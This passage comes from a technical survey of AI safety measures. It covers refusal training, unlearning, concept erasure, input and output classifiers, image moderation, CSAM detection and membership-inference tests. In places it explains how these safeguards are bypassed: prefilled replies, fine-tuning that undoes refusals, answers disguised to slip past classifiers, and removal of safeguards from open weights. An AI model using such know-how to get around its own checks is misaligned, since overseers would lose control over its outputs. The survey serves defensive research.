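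The rest of the harmful answer may therefore be almost as probable as before once the model is past the opening of its reply. This may help explain why the model in the invented world of drugs gave forbidden answers when an attacker wrote the first word of its reply, and why training on school mathematics undid many of the refusals in *Safety Pretraining*. Developers can make refusals deeper by training on replies that begin to comply and then stop. The weights still contain the knowledge after this training, but the model tends not to reveal it.

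### Unlearning and concept erasure

Unlearning tries to disable the knowledge itself. RMU, which several of the text-filtering experiments used for comparison, minimises

$$\lVert h(x_f) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha\,\lVert h(x_r) - h_0(x_r) \rVert^2,$$

where $h$ is the activity in one layer of the model and $h_0$ is that layer's activity before unlearning. For text on the unwanted subject, $x_f$, the first term pushes the activity towards a fixed random direction $u$, scaled by $c$. The second term keeps the activity for other text, $x_r$, where it was, and $\alpha$ sets the balance. Later layers then receive something close to noise whenever the subject comes up.

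RMU usually adjusts only a few layers, so the others probably retain much of what the model learned about the subject. This would explain why Shilov and colleagues could undo RMU with much less fine-tuning than they needed to undo data filtering. Circuit breaking, which works in a similar way, has been most useful when combined with filtering.

The counterpart for image models is concept erasure. Write $\epsilon(c)$ for the denoising network's estimate of the noise in a picture when the prompt is $c$, and $\epsilon(\varnothing)$ for its estimate with no prompt. The difference between them is the push that the prompt gives the picture at that step. In one common form of erasure, the developer keeps a frozen copy of the network, $\epsilon_0$, and trains the original towards

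$$\epsilon(c) = \epsilon_0(\varnothing) - \eta\,[\epsilon_0(c) - \epsilon_0(\varnothing)],$$

where $c$ is a word such as "nudity" and $\eta$ is a positive number. After training, the word pushes the picture away from what it used to produce. The developer doesn't have to collect unsafe pictures, because the frozen copy supplies the targets.

This training ties the change to particular words, so the network may still be able to draw a naked body from a description that avoids those words, or from a photograph. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos, 2026) cites research in which people easily bypassed the safeguards of image models. It also cites a newer erasure method designed to resist reworded prompts.

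A developer can instead change the text encoder so that unsafe words have less effect. In experiments by Friedrich and colleagues, this reduced unsafe output more than filtering the original corpus did. But anyone who downloads such a model can replace the altered encoder with an ordinary one.

### Guiding a picture during generation

Developers can also subtract an unsafe concept while the picture is forming, without any further training. Image generators normally exaggerate the push from the user's prompt $p$ so that the picture matches it more closely. Safety guidance removes the part of that push that leads towards an unsafe concept $u$:

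$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon(\varnothing) + s\,\big[(\epsilon(p) - \epsilon(\varnothing)) - \mu\,(\epsilon(u) - \epsilon(\varnothing))\big].$$

The number $s$ sets the strength of the prompt, and $\mu$ sets the strength of the safety term. Suppose that for one number in the compressed picture, the network estimates 0.10 with no prompt, 0.30 with the user's prompt and 0.25 with a description of unsafe content. With $s = 5$ and no safety term, the result is 1.10. Setting $\mu = 1$ lowers it to 0.35, which removes most of the prompt's influence on that number. Some versions set $\mu$ to zero where the prompt isn't leading towards the unsafe concept, which leaves harmless pictures almost unchanged.

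The network makes three estimates at each step instead of two, so this part of generation needs about 50% more compute. The weights don't change. Guidance works only if the network represents the unsafe concept well enough to steer away from it. Strict data filtering could therefore make guidance less effective, much as the language models trained without 4chan posts were harder to steer away from toxicity.

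### Classifiers around a language model

Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to the models they released in 2025, because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Anthropic has published detailed measurements of one such safeguard, a set of classifiers that check the inputs and outputs of its Claude models.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, started from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, it permits explaining high-school chemistry and forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals. They then built the classifiers in three steps:

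1. A language model without refusal training wrote requests and answers for the categories on the list.
2. A program varied these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them or adding known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safeguards.
3. The team fine-tuned two language models on the results and on a pool of harmless text. One checks the user's prompt. The other checks the answer while Claude is writing it, and stops it if the predicted harm passes a threshold at any token.

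To cover a new threat, the developer edits the list, generates new examples and retrains the classifiers, but doesn't have to retrain Claude.

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack an early version and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that works on nearly every question in a subject. In more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody got the model to answer all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. One reported jailbreak seemed to succeed, but the surrounding software had let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier flagged the answer, a fault that testing the classifier alone would not have revealed.

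The early version refused too many harmless requests to be practical for everyday use. An improved version refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% for the model alone. It refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. On a service with ten million requests a day, that would mean 38,000 extra refusals a day. If one request in 100,000 were a real attempt to get help with a weapon, the classifiers would stop about 95 of the 100 attempts each day, and nearly all the other refusals would be mistakes.

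*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes successor classifiers that read prompts and answers together. The earlier classifiers examined them separately, so attackers could disguise an answer in a way that made sense only alongside the prompt. Disguises also make the model less useful to the attacker. Two of them reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74% to 32% and 49%.

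Checking everything with a capable classifier takes a lot of computation, so the final system has two stages. The first is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the activations Claude already produces as it writes. It averages its scores over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word doesn't stop an answer. For a model with 27 billion parameters, a probe needs roughly 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations. In a trial on a month of real traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, a separate classifier, and the system combined the two scores.

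In the table, a serious vulnerability is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

| System | Serious vulnerabilities found | Ordinary traffic refused | Compute (previous system = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous system | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier for prompt and answer together | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
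| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The clearest improvement is the reduction in added compute. If the previous system added about 24% to the compute for running the model, as in the 2025 paper, the final one adds less than 1%. The new design itself probably accounts for little of the drop in refusal rate, from 0.38% in 2025 to 0.05%. Cunningham and colleagues make that comparison, but their own version of the previous system had a refusal rate of only 0.073%.

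The evidence that the final system is harder to break is weaker than the table suggests. At the previous system's rate, testers would expect to find 3.7 serious vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, and would find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. They found no universal jailbreak in an estimated 1,736 hours, but experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the version with a small and a larger classifier, using substantial effort and automated tools.

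### Moderating generated pictures

Stable Diffusion comes with a filter that checks finished pictures for 20 sensitive concepts, such as "nude". *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tested this filter and seven other classifiers on about 10,000 hand-labelled images. The average F1 score was close to 0.8 for sexual and shocking images but below 0.6 for hate, harassment and self-harm. Some classifiers trained only on real photographs did worse on AI-generated images, which often look more artistic or combine several pictures in a grid.

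Giakoumoglou and colleagues found similar gaps in 2026. They generated images with five open models, without the models' external filters, and had people rate 1,500 of the images. They then ran three moderation tools on the same images with a cut-off of 0.5. Each cell gives recall first and precision second.

| Harm | OpenAI's moderation service | Amazon Rekognition | Google's ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|
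| Sexual content | 30% / 98% | 71% / 65% | 20% / 10% |
| Violence | 69% / 93% | 63% / 94% | 37% / 59% |
| Self-harm | 15% / 93% | 65% / 18% | 59% / 9% |
| Hate | 4% / 4% | 7% / 100% | 56% / 22% |
| Stereotypes | 8% / 5% | 0% / 0% | 32% / 10% |

Raters judged about 183 of the 1,500 images sexually explicit. The percentages imply that OpenAI's tool flagged about 57 images for sexual content and was wrong about one of them, while Rekognition flagged about 200 and was wrong about 70, a false positive rate of roughly 5%. Rekognition thus found more than twice as many explicit images but raised many more false alarms.

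OpenAI's tool could catch far more with a lower cut-off. It scored a randomly chosen unsafe image above a randomly chosen safe one 92% of the time for sexual content and 95% of the time for self-harm. For stereotypes, none of the three tools did better than chance, so no cut-off would help. This is partly because OpenAI's tool and ShieldGemma have no category for hate or stereotypes, so Giakoumoglou and colleagues had to use the highest score in any category. The raters, eight people of Greek background, also agreed less about hate and stereotypes.

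Hateful images are therefore a problem for both approaches. Friedrich and colleagues found that the share of unsafe training images hardly affected how often their models produced hateful images, and these tools miss much or nearly all of the hate in generated images.

Adding another safeguard can increase wrongful refusals more than it increases safe results. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) gives results for an image generator that already had blocks on prompts and finished pictures. When the chat model could also refuse requests, the share of safe results rose from 96.9% to 97.5%, and wrongful refusals rose from 10.1% to 17.0%.

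### A classifier for images of child abuse

OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation abuse* describes using hash lists to find known CSAM and a classifier from Thorn to find new images among users' uploads. OpenAI (2026) published a model card in November for its own classifier, which it offers free to vetted organisations.

OpenAI trained and tested the classifier on material from past cases, accessed through NCMEC. Some other classifiers use proxy signals instead. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* warns that these classifiers can miss abuse in which the child's face is hidden or the nudity is not explicit, and that buyers usually can't tell which kind they are getting.

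According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer user uploads than its existing tool and find about the same number of abusive images. The company also said that flagged images were about twice as likely to contain abuse. This follows from the first estimate, because finding the same number among 52% as many flags raises precision by a factor of $1/0.52 \approx 1.9$. Fewer false alarms help reviewers, as Amazon's million mistaken reports showed.

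Early users of the classifier had varied results. Reviewers at fal, which hosts generative models, confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new CSAM. At the video company invideo AI, one flagged case in four led to a ban. These figures depend on what each company's users upload and what the company counts as a confirmed case, so they don't show whether the classifier works better in one setting than another.

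The classifier also performs unevenly across racial groups. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that the classifier's main signal caught 61.3% of the abusive images tagged as showing Black people, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. Its miss rate for images of Black people was therefore about 2.5 to 4 times as high as for the other groups. Outsiders cannot tell whether competing classifiers are any better, because their developers do not publish such figures.

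### Grok's image editing in January 2026

At the end of December 2025, Elon Musk announced that users of his social network, X, could edit any image posted there with one click, using the AI tool Grok. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) estimates that Grok produced about 3 million photorealistic, sexualised images of people on X in the 11 days from 29 December to 8 January. The researchers took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok produced on X in that period and, with the help of an AI tool, placed 12,995 in this category.

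Their definition is broad and includes people in underwear or swimwear. They also found 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children, which implies about 23,000 in total. The 95% interval for that estimate, which accounts only for sampling error, is roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

Filtering the training data could only have weakened Grok's ability to depict bodies and revealing clothes. It could not have removed the people in edited photographs, because users supplied those photographs. Removing explicit images would probably have left Grok able to put someone in a bikini, and also removing swimwear would have made it worse at generating ordinary pictures of beaches and sports. The researchers did not record the prompts or the original images, so they could not tell how many of the 3 million images were edits or how many people had consented.

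A safeguard for this case has to consider the photograph and the request together. A request for a bikini may be harmless if the subject is a cartoon character, and a picture of a woman in a bikini does not show whether she agreed to it.

X restricted the feature to paying users on 9 January and added technical limits on undressing people in photographs on 14 January. X could make both changes without retraining the model because users reached the feature through X's own service. The Center's sample ends before either change, so it does not show how well they worked. Requiring payment may make users easier to identify, but it does not prevent them from making the same images.

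### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose a filtered model produces harmful content in 20% of attempts, and a classifier misses 5%. If the two failures are independent, harmful content reaches the user in

$$0.20 \times 0.05 = 0.01,$$

or 1%, of attempts. This assumes that the classifier works as well on the attempts that get past the filtering as it does on all the others.

To see what happens without that assumption, suppose the developer measured the 5% on an unfiltered model that produced harmful content in all of 1,000 attempts, so the classifier missed 50. The filtered model produces harmful content in only 200 of the same attempts. If the 50 misses are spread evenly, 10 fall among those 200, and the joint rate is 1%. If all 50 fall among the 200, the joint rate is 5%, and the classifier misses a quarter of the harmful content it receives. The joint rate cannot exceed the smaller of the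 two failure rates.

If a developer uses the same classifier to filter the training data and to check the output, the filter and the output check are likely to miss the same kinds of material. The model learns from whatever the classifier misses in the training data, and the classifier then misses similar material in the output. A classifier that misses abuse of Black children more often than abuse of other children could do so at both stages.

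Averages can also hide a shared weakness. Suppose that for half of all attempts, the failure rates are 36% for the model and 9% for the classifier, and for the other half they are 4% and 1%. The averages are still 20% and 5%, but the joint rate is

$$\frac{0.36 \times 0.09 + 0.04 \times 0.01}{2} \approx 0.016,$$

or 1.6%. An attacker who works out which half is weaker succeeds 3.2% of the time.

Layers that work differently tend to add more protection. Cunningham and colleagues found that, on jailbreak attempts, their probe's scores correlated less with those of a separate classifier than the scores of two separate classifiers did with each other. Combining the probe with one classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers, and used less compute.

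Even a low joint rate offers limited protection against someone who can keep trying. At 1%, an attacker needs 299 independent attempts for a 95% chance of success, and at 5% only 59. But the provider of a closed-weight model can count the failed attempts. At a joint rate of 1%, the classifier catches harmful content in another 19% of attempts, so an attacker sets it off 19 times on average before succeeding. At 5%, the average is three. When ChatGPT detects an attempt to find abusive material, OpenAI removes the conversation and pauses the user's access for 24 hours, and it may close the account after repeated violations.

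With open weights, an attacker can leave out the classifier, so the rate in this example returns to 20%, and nobody counts the attempts.

### Comparing filtering with later safeguards

| | Data filtering | Refusal training, unlearning and erasure | Guidance and classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing a mistake | Teach the missing material, or retrain if the filter removed too little | Return to an earlier copy or train again | Change a setting |
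| Speed of update | Usually the next pretraining run | Another round of post-training | Hours to weeks |
| Trusted users | Need a separate model, removable modules or supplied documents | Need a separate version, though some refusals can depend on instructions | The provider can exempt their accounts |
| Harm to legitimate uses | Gaps in knowledge, the same for everyone | Refusals and damage to related subjects | Blocked requests and altered pictures |
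| After weight release | Lasts until someone teaches the missing material | Often fails after a little fine-tuning | A downloader can leave them out |

The times in the second row are rough, and they depend on how a classifier gets its rules. OpenAI uses a model called Safety Reasoner that reads the current policy and applies it to each case, so the company can change the policy faster than it could retrain a classifier. It often launches a product with strict rules and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks. This flexibility requires a lot of computation, and safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of the total compute in some recent launches. Safeguards outside a model can also stay in use after the model is replaced. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes safeguards built on the same foundations as those of the previous version.

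Harm to legitimate uses is easier to notice with added safeguards than with filtering. A user whose harmless request is blocked can complain, and the developer can count such refusals. A gap left by filtering may go unnoticed until someone tests for it, as with the older-looking mothers in models trained without pictures of children. Even when the average refusal rate is low, some users may be refused more often than others. Cunningham and colleagues' probe, for example, flagged harmless scientific requests more often than their separate classifiers did.

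Releasing the weights removes most of the advantages of later safeguards. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* points out that a corrected version of an open-weight model reaches only people who choose to adopt it. Someone who removes the safeguards by fine-tuning can also share the resulting model, so many users may not need to do this themselves. The framework therefore recommends that developers set more cautious limits on dangerous capabilities before releasing weights than they would for a model offered only through their own service.

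## What outside testers can infer about training data

A tester who queries a finished model sees the combined effect of its training data and every safeguard the developer added later. Most developers keep their corpora private, so authors, regulators and safety researchers often have to reason backwards from what the model does. Some observations take them much further than others:

| Observation | What it supports | What it leaves open |
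|---|---|---|
| The model produces harmful content | The model has this ability | Whether such content was in the corpus |
| The model refuses a harmful request | A safeguard works on that request | Whether the model learned the content |
| The model summarises a book | The corpus had text about the book | Whether it had the book itself |
| The model reproduces a long, distinctive passage or picture almost exactly | A copy was in the training data | Where the copy came from |
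| A membership test gives a high score | The training data may have included the item or something close to it | Which of the two it was, and how often the test is wrong |
| The model prefers a randomly chosen marker to the alternatives | The marked text was in the training data | How much the text affected the model |
| An internal probe flags an add-on | Someone probably adapted the model to that kind of content | What the base model's corpus held |

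A harmful output is weak evidence that the training data contained harmful material, because the model may have assembled the output from harmless parts or used information from the user's prompt. A refusal is also weak evidence that such material was absent, since safeguards can block answers that the model has learned to give.

### Reproduction of training items

Near-verbatim reproduction is much stronger evidence, because a model is very unlikely to produce a long and distinctive passage by chance. In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) estimate that if a tester tries $P$ prompts and $U$ different continuations are about equally plausible, a model that never learned the right continuation has at most about a $P/U$ chance of producing it.

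If the passage is 50 tokens long and only two tokens are plausible at each position, there are $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$, possible passages. With 1,000 prompts, the chance of an accidental match is roughly one in a trillion. The argument fails for stock phrases and number sequences, which have few plausible alternatives, and for prompts that already contain the passage.

Researchers first showed in 2023 that training images could be recovered from large image generators. Carlini, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, recovered them from Stable Diffusion and from smaller models they had trained themselves. Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, recovered them from Stable Diffusion 2.0 and Midjourney v4, among others. Some of Webster's images were largely intact copies with part of the picture changed,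 and these appeared even in systems whose developers had removed duplicates from the training data.

According to *How Diffusion Models Memorize* (2025), a model given a training image's original caption can nearly reproduce the image even when generation starts from different random noise, so coincidence is an unlikely explanation. *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models* (2026) cites findings that some models copy only part of an image, which is harder to detect than a full copy.

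Outside testers can extract very large amounts of training text from some models. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports recovering two entire copyrighted books, *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *1984*, almost word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a closed-weight model. The researchers usually made only one attempt per book, so they treat their results as a loose lower bound on how much text can be extracted and do not rank the companies' models.

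Tests that count only exact matches miss some of this copying. For one passage tested in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), the measured probability of an exact copy was zero, but the probability of a version within five small edits was 86%.

If a model reproduces a text, that shows a copy was in the training data, but not where the developer got it. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) covers 200 books and 14 models. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised most of several books, while some other models could reproduce only a few well-known passages. Those models may have learned the passages from quotations on websites without being trained on the whole book.

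A model's failure to reproduce an item is weak evidence that the item was absent from its training data, since models cannot reproduce most of what they train on. Testers can't check for illegal images by trying to get the model to reproduce them.

### Testing for membership

Membership inference tests whether a given item was in a model's training data, even if the model cannot reproduce it. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, developed an early version for commercial classifiers. One of their datasets held hospital discharge records, in which a patient's presence is itself sensitive.

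Training on a document lowers a language model's loss on it, so the simplest test flags any document with a low loss. However, a nursery rhyme or a standard software licence has a low loss in almost any model. A better test compares the model with a reference model that trained without the document:

$$s(d) = \log p_{\text{target}}(d) - \log p_{\text{reference}}(d),$$

where $p$ is the probability each model gives to document $d$, and researchers usually average the difference over the tokens. The tester flags documents whose score exceeds a threshold.

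A flag means little unless the tester knows the false positive rate and how common members are. Suppose 1% of the documents in a collection were in the training data, and a test detects 20% of them with a false positive rate of 1%. Of 100,000 documents, 1,000 are members, and the test flags 200 of these. It also flags 990 of the 99,000 non-members. The probability that a flagged document was in the training data is therefore

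$$\frac{200}{200 + 990} \approx 0.17.$$

Five out of six flagged documents would not have been in the training data. For a flagged document to be 95% likely to have been in it, the tester would need to reduce the false positive rate to about 0.01% without detecting fewer of the documents that were.

Even 20% detection is optimistic for a document that a model met only once. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, measured what a nearly ideal test could do. They re-ran the 50-billion-token midtraining stage of OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, as follows:

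1. They formed 7,814 pairs of documents, matching each pair on source, length and how well the model predicted them beforehand.
2. A coin flip decided which document of each pair went into the training data and which stayed out.
3. They replaced about 0.2% of the original training chunks with the chosen documents and kept everything else in the same order.
4. They used the institute's own released model as the reference, since it had trained on the same data apart from the replaced chunks.

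No real outsider would have such a good reference. Even with it, the test detected only 3.8% of members that appeared once, at a false positive rate of 1%. A refined version that accounted for the noise in each document's score detected 8.8%. In the example above, a document flagged by a test with a 3.8% detection rate would be only about 4% likely to be a member.

Detection improved with repetition, rising for scientific papers from 6% after one exposure to 41% after four and 79% after eight, though the figures for repeated papers each come from only about 100 pairs. Short, formulaic posts from question-and-answer sites were also easier to detect if the tester set a separate threshold for them. A membership test may therefore find text that a developer trained on many times, but it is a poor way to search for a single harmful document that a filter missed.

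### Confounding by date and style

Researchers often summarise a membership test by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. Several early tests reached about 0.8 in flawed evaluations, which took members from before a model's cut-off date and non-members from after it, so the two groups also differed in topics, names and style.

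A test can score well on such a comparison by detecting the date. *Excess Separability* (2026) cites work in which a classifier that never queried the model separated the two groups with a high AUC.

In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) built a fairer comparison from OLMo 2's public training data. They matched documents in the training data (members) with documents outside it (non-members) on vocabulary and length, and on quality and date where they could. A classifier that used only the words in each document then did no better than chance at telling the two groups apart. The best of 18 membership tests reached an average AUC of 0.68. When the team deliberately mismatched the groups, the AUC of some tests moved by as much as 0.42, so a poor choice of comparison documents can matter more than the quality of the test.

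### Why the false positive rate is unknown

Careful matching does not fully solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues argue that membership inference cannot prove that a commercial model trained on a particular item, however good the test becomes. To convince a judge, an author would have to show that the model's behaviour would be very unlikely if the developer had left the item out. The relevant false positive rate is

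$$\Pr\big[T(f, x) \text{ exceeds the threshold} \mid f \text{ trained without } x\big],$$

where $T$ is the test score, $f$ the model and $x$ the item. Estimating it directly means retraining the model many times without the item. An outsider does not have the rest of the corpus or the training procedure, and could rarely afford even one such run.

Zhang and colleagues examine three substitutes:

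- **Items published after the cut-off date** bring back the differences in topic and style.
- **Items published just before and just after the cut-off** are more alike, but they only help with recent material. The developer may also have collected that source a year earlier, in which case none of the items tested was in the data.
- **Unpublished drafts of the same item** seem ideal, but publication changes the rest of the web. If J. K. Rowling had chosen her hero's name at random, a model trained without her books would still prefer "Harry Potter" to the names she rejected, because so many other pages mention him.

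The tester also has only one model, which may by chance behave oddly on the disputed item but normally on every comparison item. A false positive rate calculated from the comparison items would not reveal this.

The argument against using membership tests to prove that a closed corpus contains an exact item is convincing. It does not rule out weaker uses, such as choosing which documents to investigate further. Membership tests are also sound when researchers control the data, as in the experiment by Banaei and colleagues.

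Near-copies in the training data can also cause false positives. Rezaei and Liu warned in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (2022) that tests often flag items that merely resemble a member of the training data. Liu, Liu and colleagues measured this effect in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026), using news articles, which many sites republish with small changes. They fine-tuned models with and without each article, and with and without its near-copies. They calibrated a test to a 1% false positive rate on models fine-tuned on neither the article nor its near-copies. When the models were fine-tuned on the near-copies but not the article itself, the test flagged 99.7% of the articles as training data.

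Even after duplicates were removed, pairs of articles below the 80% similarity threshold still caused false positives. Paraphrases caused far fewer. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned their models on the articles, which leaves a much stronger trace than a single exposure in pretraining, so the false positive rate for an ordinary pretrained model could be much lower. Their test was still good at showing that some version of an article had been in the data. This may be enough for a safety audit, because another copy of a weapons protocol is as harmful as the original, but a copyright case may depend on the exact source.

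Someone who can add text to the training data can deliberately mislead a test. In *What Really is a Member?*, Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues (2025) used such additions to push several tests well below chance, even when close paraphrases counted as members.

### Planted markers

An owner who prepares before publishing can determine a test's false positive rate without retraining a model. The simplest method is to add a random string to a web page, for example in hidden code that only a crawler is likely to read. The owner picks the string from $N$ equally likely candidates and keeps the others private. Later, the owner ranks all $N$ by the model's loss on each.

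If the model did not train on the page, it has no reason to favour the chosen string, which is then equally likely to have any rank. The chance that it ranks among the first $k$ is therefore

$$\frac{k}{N}.$$

If the owner chooses a string at random from 1,000 candidates, counting a top-ten rank as evidence of training gives a false positive rate of 1%, whatever else was in the corpus. This works because the choice was random and no one had reason to write about the string elsewhere. The method cannot help with pages already online, and a developer's quality filter may remove meaningless strings before training.

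Watermarks spread a marker through ordinary text. Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026), in *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, make small edits that preserve the meaning but cause randomly chosen pairs of words to appear together more often. They then look for the same pairs in text the model generates, so they don't need its probabilities. The method detected the watermark reliably in four fine-tuned models, even when marked text made up less than 5% of the fine-tuning data. Detection is harder for pretraining, since one owner's text would be a far smaller share of the corpus.

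### Evidence from whole collections

Testing whether a model was trained on a set of items is much easier than testing for a single item. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) proposes a test of this kind for an author who suspects that a developer used a whole set of manuscripts. A trusted third party with access to the model's probabilities compares the model's scores on the published texts with its scores on similar unpublished ones.

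The gain comes from averaging. In the OLMo 2 experiment, the member of a pair scored higher than its partner by an average of 0.71 standard deviations. This is too little to identify a single document, but the noise in an average of $n$ pairs shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$. For a test with a 5% false positive rate and 80% detection, the standard formula gives

$$n \ge \left(\frac{1.645 + 0.842}{0.71}\right)^2 \approx 12.3,$$

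so 13 pairs are enough. With an earlier public version of the model as the reference, which is what an outsider would be more likely to have, Banaei and colleagues needed 87.

Larger collections reduce noise but do not correct a poor comparison. In the same experiment, training on some scientific papers raised the log-probability of other papers, which were not in the training data, by 0.042 natural-log units per token. Training on a particular paper added only another 0.023. An author who compared papers with unrelated text could therefore become very confident of the wrong conclusion. The objection about unpublished drafts still applies, because publication can affect every text in the collection.

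*Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) tries to avoid using the model's probabilities. Its method works unless the developer used less than half of the collection.

### Stronger tests

Training reference models takes a lot of compute, so most membership tests do without them, and their weak results might only reflect weak methods. To check this, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 reference models, with 10 million to a billion parameters each, for *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025).

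LiRA is one of the strongest methods for inferring whether a document was in a model's training data. The tester trains many reference models on random halves of a dataset, so each document is in the training data of some models and missing from the others. The tester then checks whether the target model's score on a document is closer to the scores of the reference models that trained on it or of those that didn't.

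With 128 reference models, LiRA clearly beat guessing on models trained in the usual way, with one pass over the data, but its highest AUC was 0.699, for a model with 85 million parameters. The AUC for the billion-parameter model was only 0.553. Doubling the number of reference models to 256 improved the result by just 0.2%. Repeating data had a larger effect, as training a 44-million-parameter model with two passes over half the data raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744.

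These results suggest that one exposure often leaves too weak a trace for any test to detect reliably. They do not answer the objection of Zhang and colleagues, because LiRA requires the tester to sample from the training data and retrain the model. Hayes and colleagues also found no correlation between how easily a test detects a document and how easily someone can extract it, so a model may be able to reproduce a document that a membership test misses.

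### Screening image add-ons without generating images

People who want an image generator to produce a particular kind of picture usually train a LoRA, a small addition to the model's weights, and share only that file. Hosting sites receive very large numbers of these files. A site cannot test whether a LoRA produces CSAM by generating pictures with it, because generating CSAM is illegal in the United States whatever the purpose.

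In 2026, researchers at MIT, Boston University and the child-safety organisation Thorn developed a way around this, which WebWire's *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content* publicised in July. Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation without Generation*, call it Gaussian probing:

1. They attach the add-on to its base model.
2. They feed the model random noise without a prompt and run the denoising network.
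3. They record the network's internal activity at chosen layers, but never convert the result into a picture.
4. They average the activity over the denoising steps and over many samples of noise.
5. A simple classifier, trained on labelled add-ons, uses the averages to predict what kind of content the add-on was made for.

In symbols, the average for an add-on $\Delta$ is

$$\Phi(\Delta) = \frac{1}{mT}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H_t(\Delta, \nu_j),$$

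where $H_t$ is the internal activity at step $t$ and $\nu_j$ is the $j$-th of $m$ samples of noise.

The team tested the method on ordinary add-ons, add-ons for adult pornography and add-ons for CSAM. Authorised organisations kept custody of the CSAM add-ons throughout. The classifier identified all 18 CSAM add-ons for Stable Diffusion 1.5, all 34 for SDXL and all 74 for FLUX.1-dev. It wrongly flagged under 1% of ordinary add-ons for the first two models and 4.2% for FLUX.1-dev. It also flagged a few pornographic add-ons, some of which may have been trained on abuse images.

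WebWire describes this as 100% accuracy, but that is true only of the CSAM add-ons. Because the samples are small, the true miss rate could be as high as 15% for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 4% for FLUX, at the 95% confidence level. False flags could also outnumber correct ones if CSAM add-ons are rare. If 100 of 100,000 uploads were made for CSAM and the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, about ten in eleven flags would be false. The method could still reduce the number of files reviewers have to check from 100,000 to about 1,100.

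An offender may also try to disguise an add-on. Add-ons for pornography tend to change the weights more than ordinary ones do, and a classifier can use this difference to detect them from the weights alone. When Suriyakumar and colleagues rescaled the weights to hide the difference, the AUC of such a classifier fell from 0.920 to 0.832, but Gaussian probing performed no worse. They did not test other disguises and encourage further research on them.

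The method can show how someone adapted a model, but not what the base model's corpus contained. The classifier learns to recognise an add-on's effect from labelled examples that differ in their fine-tuning data. Doing the same for base corpora would require many base models trained with and without CSAM, which nobody can lawfully create. Suriyakumar and colleagues leave pretrained models to later work. A base model can also compose abusive pictures without an add-on. Two add-ons that look harmless separately could produce such pictures together, so an add-on that passes the check may still contribute to harm.

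The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has a cheaper method that does not run the model at all. Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, start from a simplified picture of an add-on's change to one layer:

$$\Delta W = \gamma\, w\, a^\top.$$

Here $a$ is the cue that triggers the change, $w$ is the direction it adds to the network's activity, and $\gamma$ is its strength. A standard matrix calculation recovers $w$ from $\Delta W$. Rescaling the file or changing the trigger word should not change $w$.

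The team trained add-ons on faces of children, youths and adults, and a classifier could tell the three types apart with an average AUC of 0.993. The team has not tested the method on CSAM add-ons. An add-on trained on children's faces can be innocent, so a real screening system would also need a signal for sexual content. One reason to inspect the weights is that the accompanying descriptions are often incomplete. Among 63,288 add-ons from a large hosting site, only about a fifth came with detailed training records, which uploaders can falsify.

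### What each level of access allows

| Access | What it adds | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs | Near-verbatim copies, refusal rates, some watermarks | Safeguards hide what the model learned |
| Token probabilities | Membership tests, ranking of planted strings, tests of collections | Needs well-matched comparison texts |
| Weights | Removing refusals, fine-tuning, internal probes | Cannot show which documents taught an ability |
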